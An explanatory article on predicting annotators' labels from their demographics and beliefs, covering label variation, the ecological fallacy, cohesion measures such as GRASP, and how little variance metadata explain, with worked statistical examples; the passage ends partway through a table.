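# Predicting how annotators label from their demographics and beliefs

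## Why annotators disagree and what is recorded about them

Annotators, called "raters" in some of the literature, label texts, images or other items so that developers can use the labels to train or test machine-learning systems. They may mark a comment as toxic, score an email for politeness or judge whether a chatbot's reply is safe, and they often disagree on questions like these. One way to model the disagreement is to predict each label from the item and from annotator metadata, which is information about the annotator such as age, gender, race, politics and opinions. Researchers dispute how well metadata predicts labels, and the answer depends on which metadata they use and what exactly they try to predict.

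Content moderation and chatbots both depend on these labels. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) describes how news sites moderate comments with Google Jigsaw's Perspective API, a classifier trained on Wikipedia moderation verdicts and samples from other online communities. Developers also fine-tune chatbots on safety labels and use such labels to check their outputs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback shapes how many chatbots respond. In this procedure, a reward model learns from human judgements to score a chatbot's outputs, and further training pushes the chatbot toward higher scores. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) points out that this requires human annotation on a large scale.

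### Disagreement and error

Most annotation projects collect three to five labels per item and keep only the most common label or the average. Kumar and colleagues had five people rate each of 107,620 social media comments on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". One comment called its target "a weirdo making memes online all day like a little lunatic". Two people found it very toxic, one moderately, one slightly and one not at all. If ratings of "moderately toxic" or higher count as toxic, the comment is labeled toxic by three votes to two, and the finished dataset doesn't distinguish it from a comment that all five rated toxic.

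Some disagreement of this kind appeared on 85% of the comments. That figure would be lower for ordinary text, because Kumar and colleagues oversampled the range of comments on which pilot raters had agreed least.

Part of any disagreement is error, because people misread, get bored or click through. Dataset builders try to filter this out. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) dropped 19 of 123 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) included five plainly inoffensive items in each person's batch and removed anyone who got one wrong. Someone who passes such checks and still calls a borderline comment harmless probably means it. Disagreement that reflects real differences in judgement is called human label variation.

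*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) summarises earlier taxonomies, which trace variation in labels to the annotator, the item, and the guidelines and setting. An item may be ambiguous or lack context. Guidelines may leave a term undefined. Davani and colleagues, for example, gave half their participants a definition of extremely offensive language and let the other half use their own. Annotator metadata could explain only the variation that comes from the annotator, alone or in combination with the item.

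Agreement statistics cannot separate error from variation. Pei and Jurgens note that using agreement to measure quality assumes there is one right answer and counts every other answer as a mistake. This assumption is reasonable for tagging parts of speech but much less so for rating offensiveness. High agreement doesn't guarantee good labels either, since raters can agree on a biased reading. In *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), nine language models agreed well on a question about violence (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but they used the answer scale out of order, with some stronger answers taking less to trigger than milder ones.

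Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, offer a way to make the distinction precise. Their annotators answered ten questions about each comment, and the model of those answers is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{answer } k)}{P(\text{answer } k-1)}=h_n-d_i-s_j-t_k$$

The left side is the log-odds that annotator $j$, answering question $i$ about comment $n$, picks answer $k$ over the next milder answer. The hatefulness of the comment is $h_n$, the difficulty of the question is $d_i$, and $t_k$ belongs to the step between the two answers. The annotator's severity is $s_j$, and the higher it is, the more hateful a comment must be before that person calls it hateful. If one annotator's severity exceeds another's by 1, their odds of picking the harsher answer differ by a factor of about 2.7 on every comment and every question. Under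 this model, two careful people *should* often give different answers, and error is a departure from an annotator's own standard.

### What researchers record

The most familiar metadata are demographic attributes, which are socially defined characteristics such as age, gender, race or education. Annotators usually report these themselves and may decline to. In Pei and Jurgens's offensiveness task, over 95% filled in the questionnaire. Aroyo and colleagues say they use demographics as proxies for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. Predicting labels from a demographic attribute assumes that people who share it label similarly, which is called the in-group similarity assumption.

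Stated beliefs and attitudes relate more directly to the judgement itself. Kumar and colleagues asked annotators whether toxic content is a problem, who should deal with it, and whether technology is good for society. Davani and colleagues had every participant complete the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, 36 statements that yield a score from 1 to 5 on each of six values: care, equality, proportionality, authority, loyalty and purity. They did this because people within one demographic group can hold quite different values.

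Studies can also record annotators' experiences. Kumar and colleagues asked participants whether they had witnessed toxic content online and whether they had been its target. They asked these questions after the rating task and acknowledge that the comments participants had just read may have affected their answers. Correlations between these answers and the labels are therefore slightly weaker evidence than they look.

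Unlike a demographic attribute, an annotator ID is arbitrary, so a model can infer nothing about a person from "annotator 72" until it has seen that person's labels. It can then learn patterns in their labelling, including habits that no questionnaire asked about. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) gave language models both the ID and demographic attributes, in a line of text that might read "unique identifier 72" followed by the annotator's race, age, gender and education. A person's profile is the full combination of attributes recorded for them.

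### What a model may predict

Much of the argument over annotator metadata comes from people measuring different things. A model can predict the majority label, the distribution of labels within a group, or the individual label that a particular annotator gave to a particular item.

A Reddit comment in the data of Kumar and colleagues reads, "Kids with hoodies are going to be our future criminals." Eight people, invented for this example, rate it as follows.

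| | Toxic | Not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | Ana, Ben, Cara | Dev |
| 35 and over | Eli, Fay | Gus, Hana |

The majority label is "toxic", by five votes to three. The group distributions are 75% "toxic" among the younger raters and 50% among the older ones. The individual labels are the eight raters' answers, including Dev's "not toxic".

Suppose a model has the label distribution for each age group exactly right. It is perfect for someone who wants to know how the groups differ, and the gap of 25 percentage points between them is large. But age doesn't help it predict individual labels here. Its best guess for the younger raters is "toxic", which is right for three of four and wrong for Dev. The older raters are evenly split, so either guess is right for two of four. The model gets five of eight labels right, the same as if it had ignored age and answered "toxic" every time.

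Accuracy is not the only possible score, though, and three others are common in this literature:

- Macro F1 computes an F1 score for each class, which balances how many of the model's predictions of that class are right against how many true cases it finds, and then averages the classes with equal weight.
- AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
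- Explained variance is the share of the spread in the labels that the predictions account for.

The choice of metric affects how much the same age gap appears to help in predicting the eight example labels. Always answering "toxic" gives a macro F1 of 0.38, because the model never finds a "not toxic" label. Answering "toxic" for the younger raters and "not toxic" for the older ones raises macro F1 to 0.62, while accuracy stays at five of eight. If the model outputs the two group percentages as scores, AUC rises from 0.5 to 0.63 and explained variance from zero to about 7%. Orlikowski and colleagues chose macro F1 because they consider every point on a rating scale equally important to get right, and because one class dominates in some of their data.

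### How often papers say who annotated

Testing any of this requires data that link each label to its annotator's metadata, and such data are scarce. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia et al., 2026) surveyed 1,603 papers from the main natural-language-processing venues between 2018 and 2025, using a language model to extract what they reported about their 2,667 annotation tasks. On a hand-checked sample, the model's labels agreed with the final human labels about as well as human coders agreed with each other.

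Authors usually report how they recruited annotators (90.4% of tasks) and how many items were labelled (86.0%). They report demographics much less often. The share of tasks with any figures on age rose from 0.8% in 2018–2021 to 7.3% in 2022–2025, and the share with any on gender rose from 1.0% to 8.3%. Political orientation is reported for 15 of 2,667 tasks. The rate for education was 47.0% in the later period, but this is inflated because the coding rules counted education as reported whenever a paper used highly expert annotators. The survey did not track race.

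Even these low figures are probably too high. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found the papers they surveyed by searching for annotation-related keywords, which favours authors who pay attention to annotation. A paper also counts as reporting age if it gives only its annotators' age range, which isn't enough to match a label to a person's age.

### The datasets that recur

As a result, research on annotator metadata relies on a small number of datasets, most of them built to study disagreement. The table lists each dataset with the size its creators report.

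| Dataset | Task | Size | Recorded about annotators | Items per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity ratings of Kumar and colleagues | Toxicity of social media comments | 107,620 comments, 17,280 annotators | Gender, age, race, LGBTQ+ status, religion, politics, parenthood, education; attitudes; experience of toxic content | 20 per survey |
| Measuring Hate Speech, from Kennedy and colleagues | Ten questions on the hatefulness of comments | 50,070 comments, 11,143 annotators | Race, gender, sexuality, religion, education, income; attitudes to social media and hate speech | 26 |
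| POPQUORN, from Pei and Jurgens | Offensiveness, politeness, question answering, email rewriting | 7,647 items, 1,484 annotators | Gender, race, age, education, occupation | About 50 for the rating tasks, about 10 for the others |
| DICES-350, from Aroyo and colleagues | Safety of chatbot replies | 350 conversations, 104 annotators after filtering | Gender, race, age, education | 350 |
| DICES-990, from Aroyo and colleagues | Safety of chatbot replies | 990 conversations, 173 annotators | Country, gender, age, education | Roughly 400 |
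| D3CODE, from Davani and colleagues | Offensiveness of comments | 4,554 comments, 4,309 annotators in 21 countries | Gender, age, country, socio-economic status; moral values | 40 |
| DEMO, from Orlikowski and colleagues | Intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety, sentiment | 21,632 texts, 2,614 annotators | Gender, age, race, education | 41 to 350, depending on the task |

The version of Measuring Hate Speech that most people can download has 39,565 comments and 7,912 annotators, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech*. The full corpus is larger, so studies that name the same dataset may report different totals. DEMO combines five existing corpora, which Orlikowski and colleagues converted to one set of attributes. Its offensiveness and politeness data come from POPQUORN and its safety data from DICES-350. Results on DEMO and POPQUORN may therefore rest on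 the same people's labels and should not count as two independent findings.

The datasets also suit different questions. D3CODE has thousands of annotators with 40 items each, which is good for comparing groups but gives a model little data for learning any one person's habits. In DICES-350, every annotator rated all 350 conversations, so individual habits are easy to see. But the design called for only ten people in each combination of age group and race, and two or three unusual raters can shift the average of a group that small.

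## The assumption that people who share a label annotate alike

Critics have stated the in-group similarity assumption more plainly than the people who build on it. *Voices in a Crowd* (Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas, 2024) sorts methods for handling disagreement into two families. Disagreement-based methods replace an item's single correct label with the spread of labels it received. Metadata-based methods give the model metadata about the annotators along with the text. Vitsakis and colleagues object that metadata-based methods rest on the "erroneous assumption" that most people who share a metadata value, such as women, "will also exhibit similar patterns of behaviour". Elsewhere they state the assumption without the word "most". If they are right, a metadata-based model groups together people who disagree, and what it learns about the group describes only some of them.

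Their evidence on this point comes from other people's work. They cite Beck and colleagues (2023) and Hwang and colleagues (2023) for the finding that demographics don't necessarily predict behaviour, and Lee and colleagues (2023) for the suspicion that reported gains hold only on particular datasets. They also cite psychologists on the weak correlation between what people report about themselves and what they do, which seems a better argument against attitude questionnaires than against asking someone's age. They prefer to cluster annotators by their labels and look at the metadata only afterwards.

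Eve Fleisig, who developed one of the methods they criticise, has made a similar complaint. In their review *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) write that "perspectivist" research, which treats disagreement as information worth keeping, often assumes demographic factors alone can characterise disagreement well. One of their counterexamples is Fleisig's own earlier model of hate speech labels, in which race helped to predict disagreement but gender and education did not. People's social media use and opinions about toxic content helped a great deal.

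None of these authors says how alike the members of a group would have to be. "Alike" could mean at least five things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

### Five meanings of "alike"

$Y_{a,i}$ is the label that annotator $a$ gives item $i$ (1 for "toxic", 0 for "not toxic"), and $G_a$ is the annotator's value for some attribute.

| Claim | In words | In notation |
|---|---|---|
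| Group difference | The groups' average labels differ on some items | $E[Y_{a,i}\mid G_a=g]\neq E[Y_{a,i}\mid G_a=h]$ |
| Cohesion | Two members of a group agree more often than a member and an outsider do | $P(Y_{a,i}=Y_{b,i}\mid G_a=G_b=g)>P(Y_{a,i}=Y_{b,i}\mid G_a=g,\,G_b\neq g)$ |
| Predictive gain | Knowing the attribute reduces error on individual labels from the annotators in the data | $E[L(Y_{a,i},f(i,G_a))]<E[L(Y_{a,i},f_0(i))]$ for $a\in S$ |
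| Transfer | The reduction also appears for people the model has never seen | The same inequality for $a\notin S$ |
| Interchangeability | For someone who knows the attribute, learning which member gave the label adds nothing | $P(Y_{a,i}=1\mid a,\,G_a=g)=P(Y_{a,i}=1\mid G_a=g)$ for every member $a$ |

Here $S$ is the set of annotators in the training data, and the loss $L$ is any measure of how wrong a prediction is. The predictor $f$ uses the attribute, and $f_0$ does not.

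The claims become more demanding down the table, with one technical exception. If everyone labelled the same way, the members of any group would be interchangeable even though no groups differed. Interchangeability is therefore an interesting claim about an attribute only when the groups also differ.

Interchangeable annotators can still disagree. If every member of a group has a 60% chance of calling a comment toxic, two of them will agree only 52% of the time. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on modelling disagreement, cites a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that annotators were inconsistent with their own answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Showing that a group's members are not interchangeable therefore requires evidence of stable differences between them, not just disagreement.

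### Why each claim can hold without the next

Suppose that 55% of a large group A and 70% of a large group B call a comment toxic. Two random members of A agree if both say "toxic" or both say "not toxic", which happens with probability $0.55^2+0.45^2=0.505$. A random member of A and a random member of B agree with probability $0.55\times0.70+0.45\times0.30=0.52$. Members of A therefore agree with each other less often than they agree with members of B, even though the two groups' averages differ.

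This looks odd, but A is nearly split down the middle, so another member of A is close to a coin flip. Members of B lean firmly towards "toxic", which is also the slightly more common answer in A. In general, if a share $p$ of group A and a share $q$ of group B say "toxic", then

$$P(\text{agree within A})-P(\text{agree across groups})=(p-q)(2p-1)$$

and this is negative whenever A leans the same way as B but less strongly. Two members of B agree 58% of the time, so B does have cohesion. The average of the two within-group figures is 54.25%, which beats the cross-group figure by exactly $(p-q)^2$. A group difference thus guarantees a little cohesion on average over two groups of equal weight, but a gap of 15 percentage points buys only 2.25 points of extra agreement.

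Real groups also differ in how much their members agree with one another. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) compares experts, novices and crowd workers who rated arguments. Experts agreed with one another the most, though still not very much, and crowd workers agreed the least on one of the two collections of arguments. Knowing that two people are both experts is therefore a stronger reason to expect the same answer from them than knowing that both are crowd workers, even though "expert" and "crowd worker" are values of the same attribute, type of annotator.

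Cohesion can in turn leave the accuracy of individual predictions unchanged. Take two comments. On one, 60% of group A and 90% of group B say "toxic", and on the other the percentages are reversed. Averaged over both comments, people agree with members of their own group 67% of the time and with the other group 58% of the time, so each group has cohesion. But a majority of each group calls each comment toxic. The best guess is "toxic" for everyone, and it is right 75% of the time whether or not the guesser knows the group. (Comparing how often each group says "toxic" overall would reveal nothing at all here, since both do so 75% of the time.)

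As with the eight raters of the hoodie comment, whether the attribute improves prediction depends on the loss. If groups A and B are equally large, the best guess for the single comment that 55% of A and 70% of B call toxic is again "toxic" for both, so accuracy is 62.5% with or without the attribute. Log loss does improve. It is the average of $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability that the model gave to the label that occurred, so lower is better and a coin flip scores 0.693. A model that outputs the overall rate of 62.5% for everyone has a log loss of 0.662. If it outputs 55% for members of A and 70% for members of B, the log loss falls to 0.650. This gain is useful to someone who needs well-calibrated probabilities, but it is under 2% of the original loss.

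A person's demographics may add nothing to a model that has already learned from that person's past labels. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) suggest this could explain why group information did not significantly improve their model, which had a separate layer for each annotator.

A predictive gain may then fail to transfer to new people. Suppose half of all annotators are strict and have an 80% chance of calling any comment toxic, the other half are lenient and have a 40% chance, and strictness is unrelated to demographics. A small dataset contains only one woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, and she is lenient. A model that ignores her profile will predict "toxic", because 60% of all labels are "toxic", and it will be right about her 40% of the time. A model that uses her profile can learn to predict "not toxic" for her and be right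 60% of the time. But the next woman with the same profile is as likely to be strict as lenient, so predicting "not toxic" for her will be right only 40% of the time, while predicting "toxic" would be right 60% of the time.

So the profile worked as an annotator ID. The model learned one woman's labeling habits and then attributed them to someone else. This risk grows with the number of attributes, because fewer people share a more detailed profile. An annotator-disjoint split, in which nobody in the test set appears in training, tests whether such a gain transfers to new annotators.

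Finally, a demographic label can improve predictions for new annotators even when people who share it annotate differently. Suppose that 60% of parents and 40% of non-parents are strict, the rest are lenient as defined above, and the two groups are the same size. Parents then call 64% of comments toxic and non-parents 56%. Using these rates to predict new people's labels reduces log loss from 0.673 to 0.670, while knowing whether each person is strict or lenient would reduce it to 0.587. Parenthood in this example therefore captures very little of the difference between annotators.

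### A clear difference that predicts little

Studies of annotators often report a significance test, and these tests can make a modest attribute look powerful. Suppose that 500 people from each of two groups rate a comment from 1 to 5. The group means are 2.75 and 3.25, and the variance within each group is 1. The usual test statistic for a difference between two means is

$$t=\frac{3.25-2.75}{\sqrt{1/500+1/500}}\approx 7.9$$

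The groups almost certainly differ. If they did not, a value this extreme would occur less than once in a trillion tries.

Group membership explains 5.9% of the variance in these ratings. Each group's mean lies 0.25 from the overall mean of 3, so the between-group variance is $0.25^2=0.0625$, out of a total variance of 1.0625. A model that predicts 3 for everyone has a typical error (the root of the mean squared error) of about 1.03 points. Predicting each group's own mean reduces the typical error to 1.00, a 3% improvement. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a random member of the lower-rating group will give a higher rating than a random member of the other group about 36% of the time.

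The two calculations lead to different conclusions because $t$ grows with the number of people and explained variance doesn't. With 5,000 people in each group, $t$ would be 25, but membership would still explain only 5.9% of the variance. A large study is good at detecting a difference between groups, but its p-value doesn't measure how well the attribute predicts any one person's label.

*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports results of this kind from about 3,000 annotation assignments on social media content about US elections. The strongest association was between annotators' political ideology and the label "speculation" ($p<0.001$, Cramér's V = 0.27). Cramér's V measures association between categories on a scale from 0 to 1, and for a yes-or-no label its square is the share of variance that the groups explain. Ideology therefore explains about 7% of the variation in who saw speculation.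 Annotators' area of residence had significant effects on all five labels, with V between about 0.08 and 0.15, so it explains between about 0.6% and 2.3% of the variation in each.

### The ecological fallacy

Social scientists met a more extreme version of this problem when they had data about places but not about the people living there. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist W. S. Robinson listed well-known studies of voting, crime and birth rates that correlated percentages across areas to learn about individuals. He used the 1930 US census, from which he could calculate both area-level and individual-level correlations, to check whether the first could substitute for the second.

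Among people aged ten and over, 16.3% of Black residents were illiterate, six times the rate of 2.7% among white residents. The correlation between race and illiteracy across individuals was only 0.203, because most people in both groups could read. Robinson also correlated the percentage of Black residents with the percentage of illiterate residents across the 48 states, and again across the Census Bureau's nine regions. He did the same for foreign birth.

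| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | States | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

For race, the regional correlation is more than four times the individual one. For foreign birth, the two correlations have opposite signs. Immigrants were more often illiterate than people born in the country (9.9% against 3.1%), but they tended to settle in states where few native-born people were illiterate, so states with many immigrants had low illiteracy. Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian found in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data. Their corrected state correlation for foreign birth is −0.46, which is still negative.

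The two correlations can differ because they use different counts. For New England, the regional correlation uses only the totals of 76,000 Black residents and 244,000 illiterate residents. The individual correlation also depends on how many residents were both Black and illiterate. That number was 4,000, but the same totals would allow any number from zero to 76,000.

Robinson also gives the exact relation between the correlations. Rearranged, it is

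$$r=\eta_X\eta_Y\,r_e+\sqrt{1-\eta_X^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_Y^2}\;r_w$$

where $r$ is the correlation across all individuals, $r_e$ the correlation across areas, weighted by population, and $r_w$ the average correlation among people within an area. The quantity $\eta_X^2$ is the share of the variance in $X$ that lies between areas, and $\eta_Y^2$ is the same for $Y$. If areas differ much less than the people inside them do, both shares are small and the correlation across areas contributes little to $r$, however close to 1 it may be.

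Robinson never called this a fallacy. Gelman (2011), in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics*, quotes an article by Hubert and Wainer that credits Selvin with the name "ecological fallacy" in 1958 and traces the idea back at least to the psychologist E. L. Thorndike in 1939. Epidemiologists use the term narrowly, and the definition quoted in *What can ecological studies tell us about death?* is the mistake of assuming that an association between two group-level variables equals the association between the same variables in individuals.

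In an article from Harvard Medical School, the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh says that people overinterpreted Robinson's paper to mean that only analysis of individual-level data is sensible. Firebaugh's example is the 1968 presidential election. The segregationist George Wallace did better in areas with more Black residents, although Black people were less likely to vote for him, so white people must have been more likely to vote for him when they lived in those areas. The group-level pattern was therefore informative about white voters, though misleading about Black voters. S. V. Subramanian and colleagues reanalyzed the census data and likewise found that illiteracy was higher among both Black and white residents in states with legal segregation, with the larger effect on Black residents.

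### Whether annotation research commits it

Unlike the people Robinson criticised, annotation researchers usually have each person's labels and gender or age, so comparing women's labels with men's already measures an individual-level association. This corresponds to Robinson's individual-level correlation of 0.203, not his group-level correlation of 0.946. Researchers would commit the narrow fallacy if, for example, they correlated countries' average moral values with their average offensiveness ratings and treated the result as a fact about individuals.

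The more likely mistake is to assume that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) use "ecological fallacy" in this broader sense. Their example is the finding that white annotators are on average more likely to label African-American Vernacular English as toxic, which doesn't make it true of every white annotator. They do not assume that earlier work commits the fallacy, though they say a hasty reading might suggest it, and they grant that group attributes can help predict individual decisions as base rates or priors.

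A group's average can help predict how a member will label, even though it doesn't describe every member. If 70% of a group call a comment toxic and nothing else is known about a new member, 70% is the right probability to assign to that member calling it toxic. The fallacy would be to assume that this person holds the group's view, or to keep the estimate at 70% after their own labels suggest a different probability.

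The earlier example of parents and non-parents shows how quickly a prior of this kind loses importance. Before a new annotator has labelled anything, the chance that the next label is "toxic" is 64% for a parent and 56% for a non-parent. If the annotator then calls five comments in a row toxic, the odds that the annotator is strict rise by a factor of $2^5=32$, because a strict person is twice as likely as a lenient one to give each of these labels. The odds go from 1.5 to 48 for a parent and from about 0.67 to 21 for a non-parent. The chance that the next label is "toxic" is now 79% for the parent and 78% for the non-parent, so the gap has shrunk from eight percentage points to one.

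### What a metadata-based method has to assume

Vitsakis and colleagues' criticism is fair for some uses of metadata but too broad for others. A model that receives only the text and a demographic profile must give the same prediction for everyone with that profile, so anyone who presents its output as what a particular woman thinks is relying on the strongest claim in the table. But the model can reduce error on new annotators even if that claim is false, because transfer is enough for that.

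The people who build such models also tend to claim something weaker. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) hypothesizes that models capture diverse perspectives better if they have demographic structure as an inductive bias, a built-in preference that guides what a model learns from limited data. The paper tests models on individual ratings, including those of annotators they have not encountered. Demographic structure could improve predictions and help them transfer to new annotators even if people with the same profile often disagreed.

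Xu and Jurgens describe models by their degree of pooling, the extent to which a model shares what it learns from one annotator with the others. A fully pooled model learns a single labelling function for all annotators, while an unpooled model learns each annotator separately. A partially pooled model can, for example, give each annotator their own parameters but draw them towards a common average, so that someone with few labels gets predictions near that average and someone with many gets predictions based on their own labels. None of the disagreement-aware models in the survey pools fully, and Xu and Jurgens find partial pooling the most successful approach. However, they warn that pooling towards demographic groups can understate the variation within them, and that a model which assumes group identity uniformly predicts behaviour risks the ecological fallacy.

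There is also a reason to record demographics even if none of the five claims is true. Fleisig and colleagues argue that people from a range of backgrounds should be heard even if they often agree, and that groups may differ on particular topics even when they don't differ across a whole dataset. Without the metadata, nobody could check whose labels a dataset contains or where those differences occur.

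## How far groups differ and how much of the variation that explains

Annotators from different demographic groups give different labels on average, at least on some tasks. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) cites a fairly small study by Larimore and colleagues (2021), in which White and non-White annotators rated tweets differently, especially tweets about topics such as police brutality or antiracist politics.

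Goyal and colleagues tested whether people rate comments about their own group differently than outsiders do. They used three pools of US raters aged 18 to 35, made up of African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and a control pool of people who were neither. Each pool rated the same online comments, many of which mentioned one of the two groups, and the pools differed significantly in how toxic they found identity-related comments. Screening may have narrowed the gap, because candidates saw an explanation for each practice question they got wrong and needed at least 75% right to take part. But the practice questions left out ambiguous comments about the two groups, so the screening didn't teach raters a "correct" answer where their views were most likely to differ.

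Pei and Jurgens measured the size of such differences by regressing the rating, from 1 to 5, on the annotator's gender, race, age and education for each of POPQUORN's rating tasks. Each item has its own intercept, so the coefficients compare people who rated the same text. Asterisks mark p < 0.05.

| | Offensiveness of comments | Politeness of emails |
|---|---|---|
| Black, compared with Asian | +0.18* | +0.19* |
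| White, compared with Asian | −0.10* | +0.06* |
| Hispanic or Latino, compared with Asian | −0.41* | +0.06 |
| Women, compared with men | −0.02 | −0.04* |
| Aged 60 to 64, compared with the youngest | +0.31* | +0.25* |
| College degree, compared with high school | −0.02 | −0.15* |

These differences are all less than half a point on a five-point scale. Some may reflect how people use rating scales rather than what they think of the text. Black annotators and those aged 60 to 64 gave higher ratings on both tasks, as they would if they tended to pick higher numbers regardless of the text.

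Pei and Jurgens also compared their offensiveness ratings with the same comments' scores in an earlier dataset, Ruddit. White annotators' average ratings correlated with the Ruddit scores at 0.66, against about 0.4 for Black and for Asian annotators. They suggest that White people probably did most of the original annotation, but the gap seems like weak evidence for this. Each comment has 8.7 ratings on average and the sample mirrors the US population, so the average for Black or Asian annotators is often one person's rating. Averages of fewer ratings are noisier, which lowers the correlation regardless of who did the original annotation.

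Results on gender are less consistent. Goyal and colleagues mention that women gave lower toxicity ratings than men in a dataset of Wikipedia comments, but Biester and colleagues (2022) found no significant differences between men and women in four language tasks. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, cite that null result because it matches their own on sexist tweets, where the majority labels of men and women agreed 74% of the time.

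An attribute with no effect by itself may still matter in combination with another. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work by Homan and colleagues on safety ratings that found no substantial differences between races or between genders, but found differences between groups defined by both. This can happen when, for example, White men and White women differ from other raters in opposite directions.

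### Agreement inside and outside a group

GRASP is a method for measuring cohesion, which a difference in averages doesn't guarantee. Prabhakaran and colleagues apply it to DICES-350 and D3CODE.

They first measure agreement within a group. Several measures would do, but their main results use Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is how often two members of the group disagree about the same item. $D_e$ is how often they would disagree if each rater gave the same mix of answers but assigned them to items at random. The calculation is then repeated with pairs of one member and one outsider. Dividing the first result by the second gives the group association index, which is 1 if members agree with each other as much as they agree with outsiders.

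Standard significance tests assume independent observations, but two ratings by the same person are not independent, so Prabhakaran and colleagues use a permutation test. They shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters, keep each rater's labels unchanged, and recalculate the index. After many shuffles, they count how often a random group produced a value as extreme as the real one. Some of the many groups they test will look unusual by chance, so they also report which results remain significant after correcting for the number of tests.

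| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with outsiders | Index | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DICES-350 (safety)* | | | | |
| Women | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 | No |
| Latine raters | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 | Before correction only |
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 | Yes |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 | Before correction only |
| *D3CODE (offensiveness)* | | | | |
| Women | 0.110 | 0.108 | 1.02 | No |
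| North Americans | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.31 | Yes |
| Sub-Saharan Africans | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.36 | Yes |

In DICES-350, neither age nor gender alone had a significant index, but combining gender with race produced significant results. White men agreed with each other unusually often, mostly because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". White women agreed with each other less than with people outside their group. These groups are tiny, though, with only nine White men and nine Asian women in the dataset.

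The index can also exceed 1 for a group that has no distinctive view. Suppose everyone applies the same standard, but one group is more careful, so its members' ratings correlate with the standard at 0.6 and everyone else's at 0.5. If people's errors are unrelated, the ratings of two members correlate at $0.6\times0.6=0.36$, and those of a member and an outsider at $0.6\times0.5=0.30$. The ratio is 1.2, which would be significant in a permutation test with enough raters. For the less careful group, the ratio is 0.83.

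Differences in care could explain much of the pattern in DICES-350, where some groups are above 1 and their counterparts are below it. They can't explain the result for regions in D3CODE, because differences in care alone would push some regions below 1, and all eight have an index of at least 1, six of them significantly above 1 before correction. People from the same region do seem to share some tendencies in how they label, but these are weak. The alpha between two North Americans is 0.143, which is close to chance and only slightly higher than the 0.110 between a North American and someone from elsewhere.

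Groups show even less cohesion in a task unrelated to toxicity. In *P1SCO*, Cercas Curry, De Francisci Morales and Aiello (2026) had 543 British and American annotators mark the social intentions they saw in comments, such as support, conflict or fun. They calculated agreement separately among women, men, Americans and Britons for each of 12 labels on each of three platforms. Agreement within the group was more than 0.05 higher than agreement among all annotators in only 2 of these 144 comparisons.

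*Is psychology getting race wrong?* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which psychologist Joel Martinez had Black, Latino and White Americans rate how racist anti-immigrant tweets were. White participants gave lower ratings on average, but people of the same race disagreed with each other as much as participants in general did.

### What share of the variance metadata explain

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, asked how much of the variation in labels all the recorded metadata explain together. They call the metadata "persona variables", and their model, in the notation of the statistics language R, is

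`annotation ~ persona variables + (1 | text_id)`

Written out, this is

$$y_{a,i}=\beta_0+\mathbf{x}_a\cdot\boldsymbol{\beta}+u_i+\varepsilon_{a,i}$$

where $y_{a,i}$ is annotator $a$'s rating of text $i$, $\mathbf{x}_a$ is the annotator's metadata, $u_i$ is how high or low people in general rate that text, and $\varepsilon_{a,i}$ is everything else. The share of variance that the metadata explain is

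$$R^2_{\text{marginal}}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbf{x}_a\cdot\boldsymbol{\beta})}{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbf{x}_a\cdot\boldsymbol{\beta})+\mathrm{Var}(u_i)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_{a,i})}$$

Hu and Collier report that metadata about annotators explained 1.4% to 10.6% of the variation in labels across ten annotation tasks, though their table includes one lower value, 0.5%. For comparison, they ran a similar regression on how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election, where metadata explained 71.9% of the variation.

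That comparison is somewhat unfair to the annotation tasks. Part of the variance in toxicity ratings comes from annotators agreeing that some comments are more toxic than others, which no fact about an annotator could explain. The election question is a single item, so all of its variance is between people. A fairer measure removes $\mathrm{Var}(u_i)$ from the denominator and gives the share of *disagreement about the same text* that metadata explain. Hu and Collier don't report this share, but it can be calculated from their figures, and the last column below gives it for six of the ten tasks.

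| Task | Metadata | Share of all variance | Share of disagreement about the same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability, volunteers in 87 countries | Demographics | 0.5% | 1% |
| Politeness, POPQUORN | Demographics | 1.4% | 2.5% |
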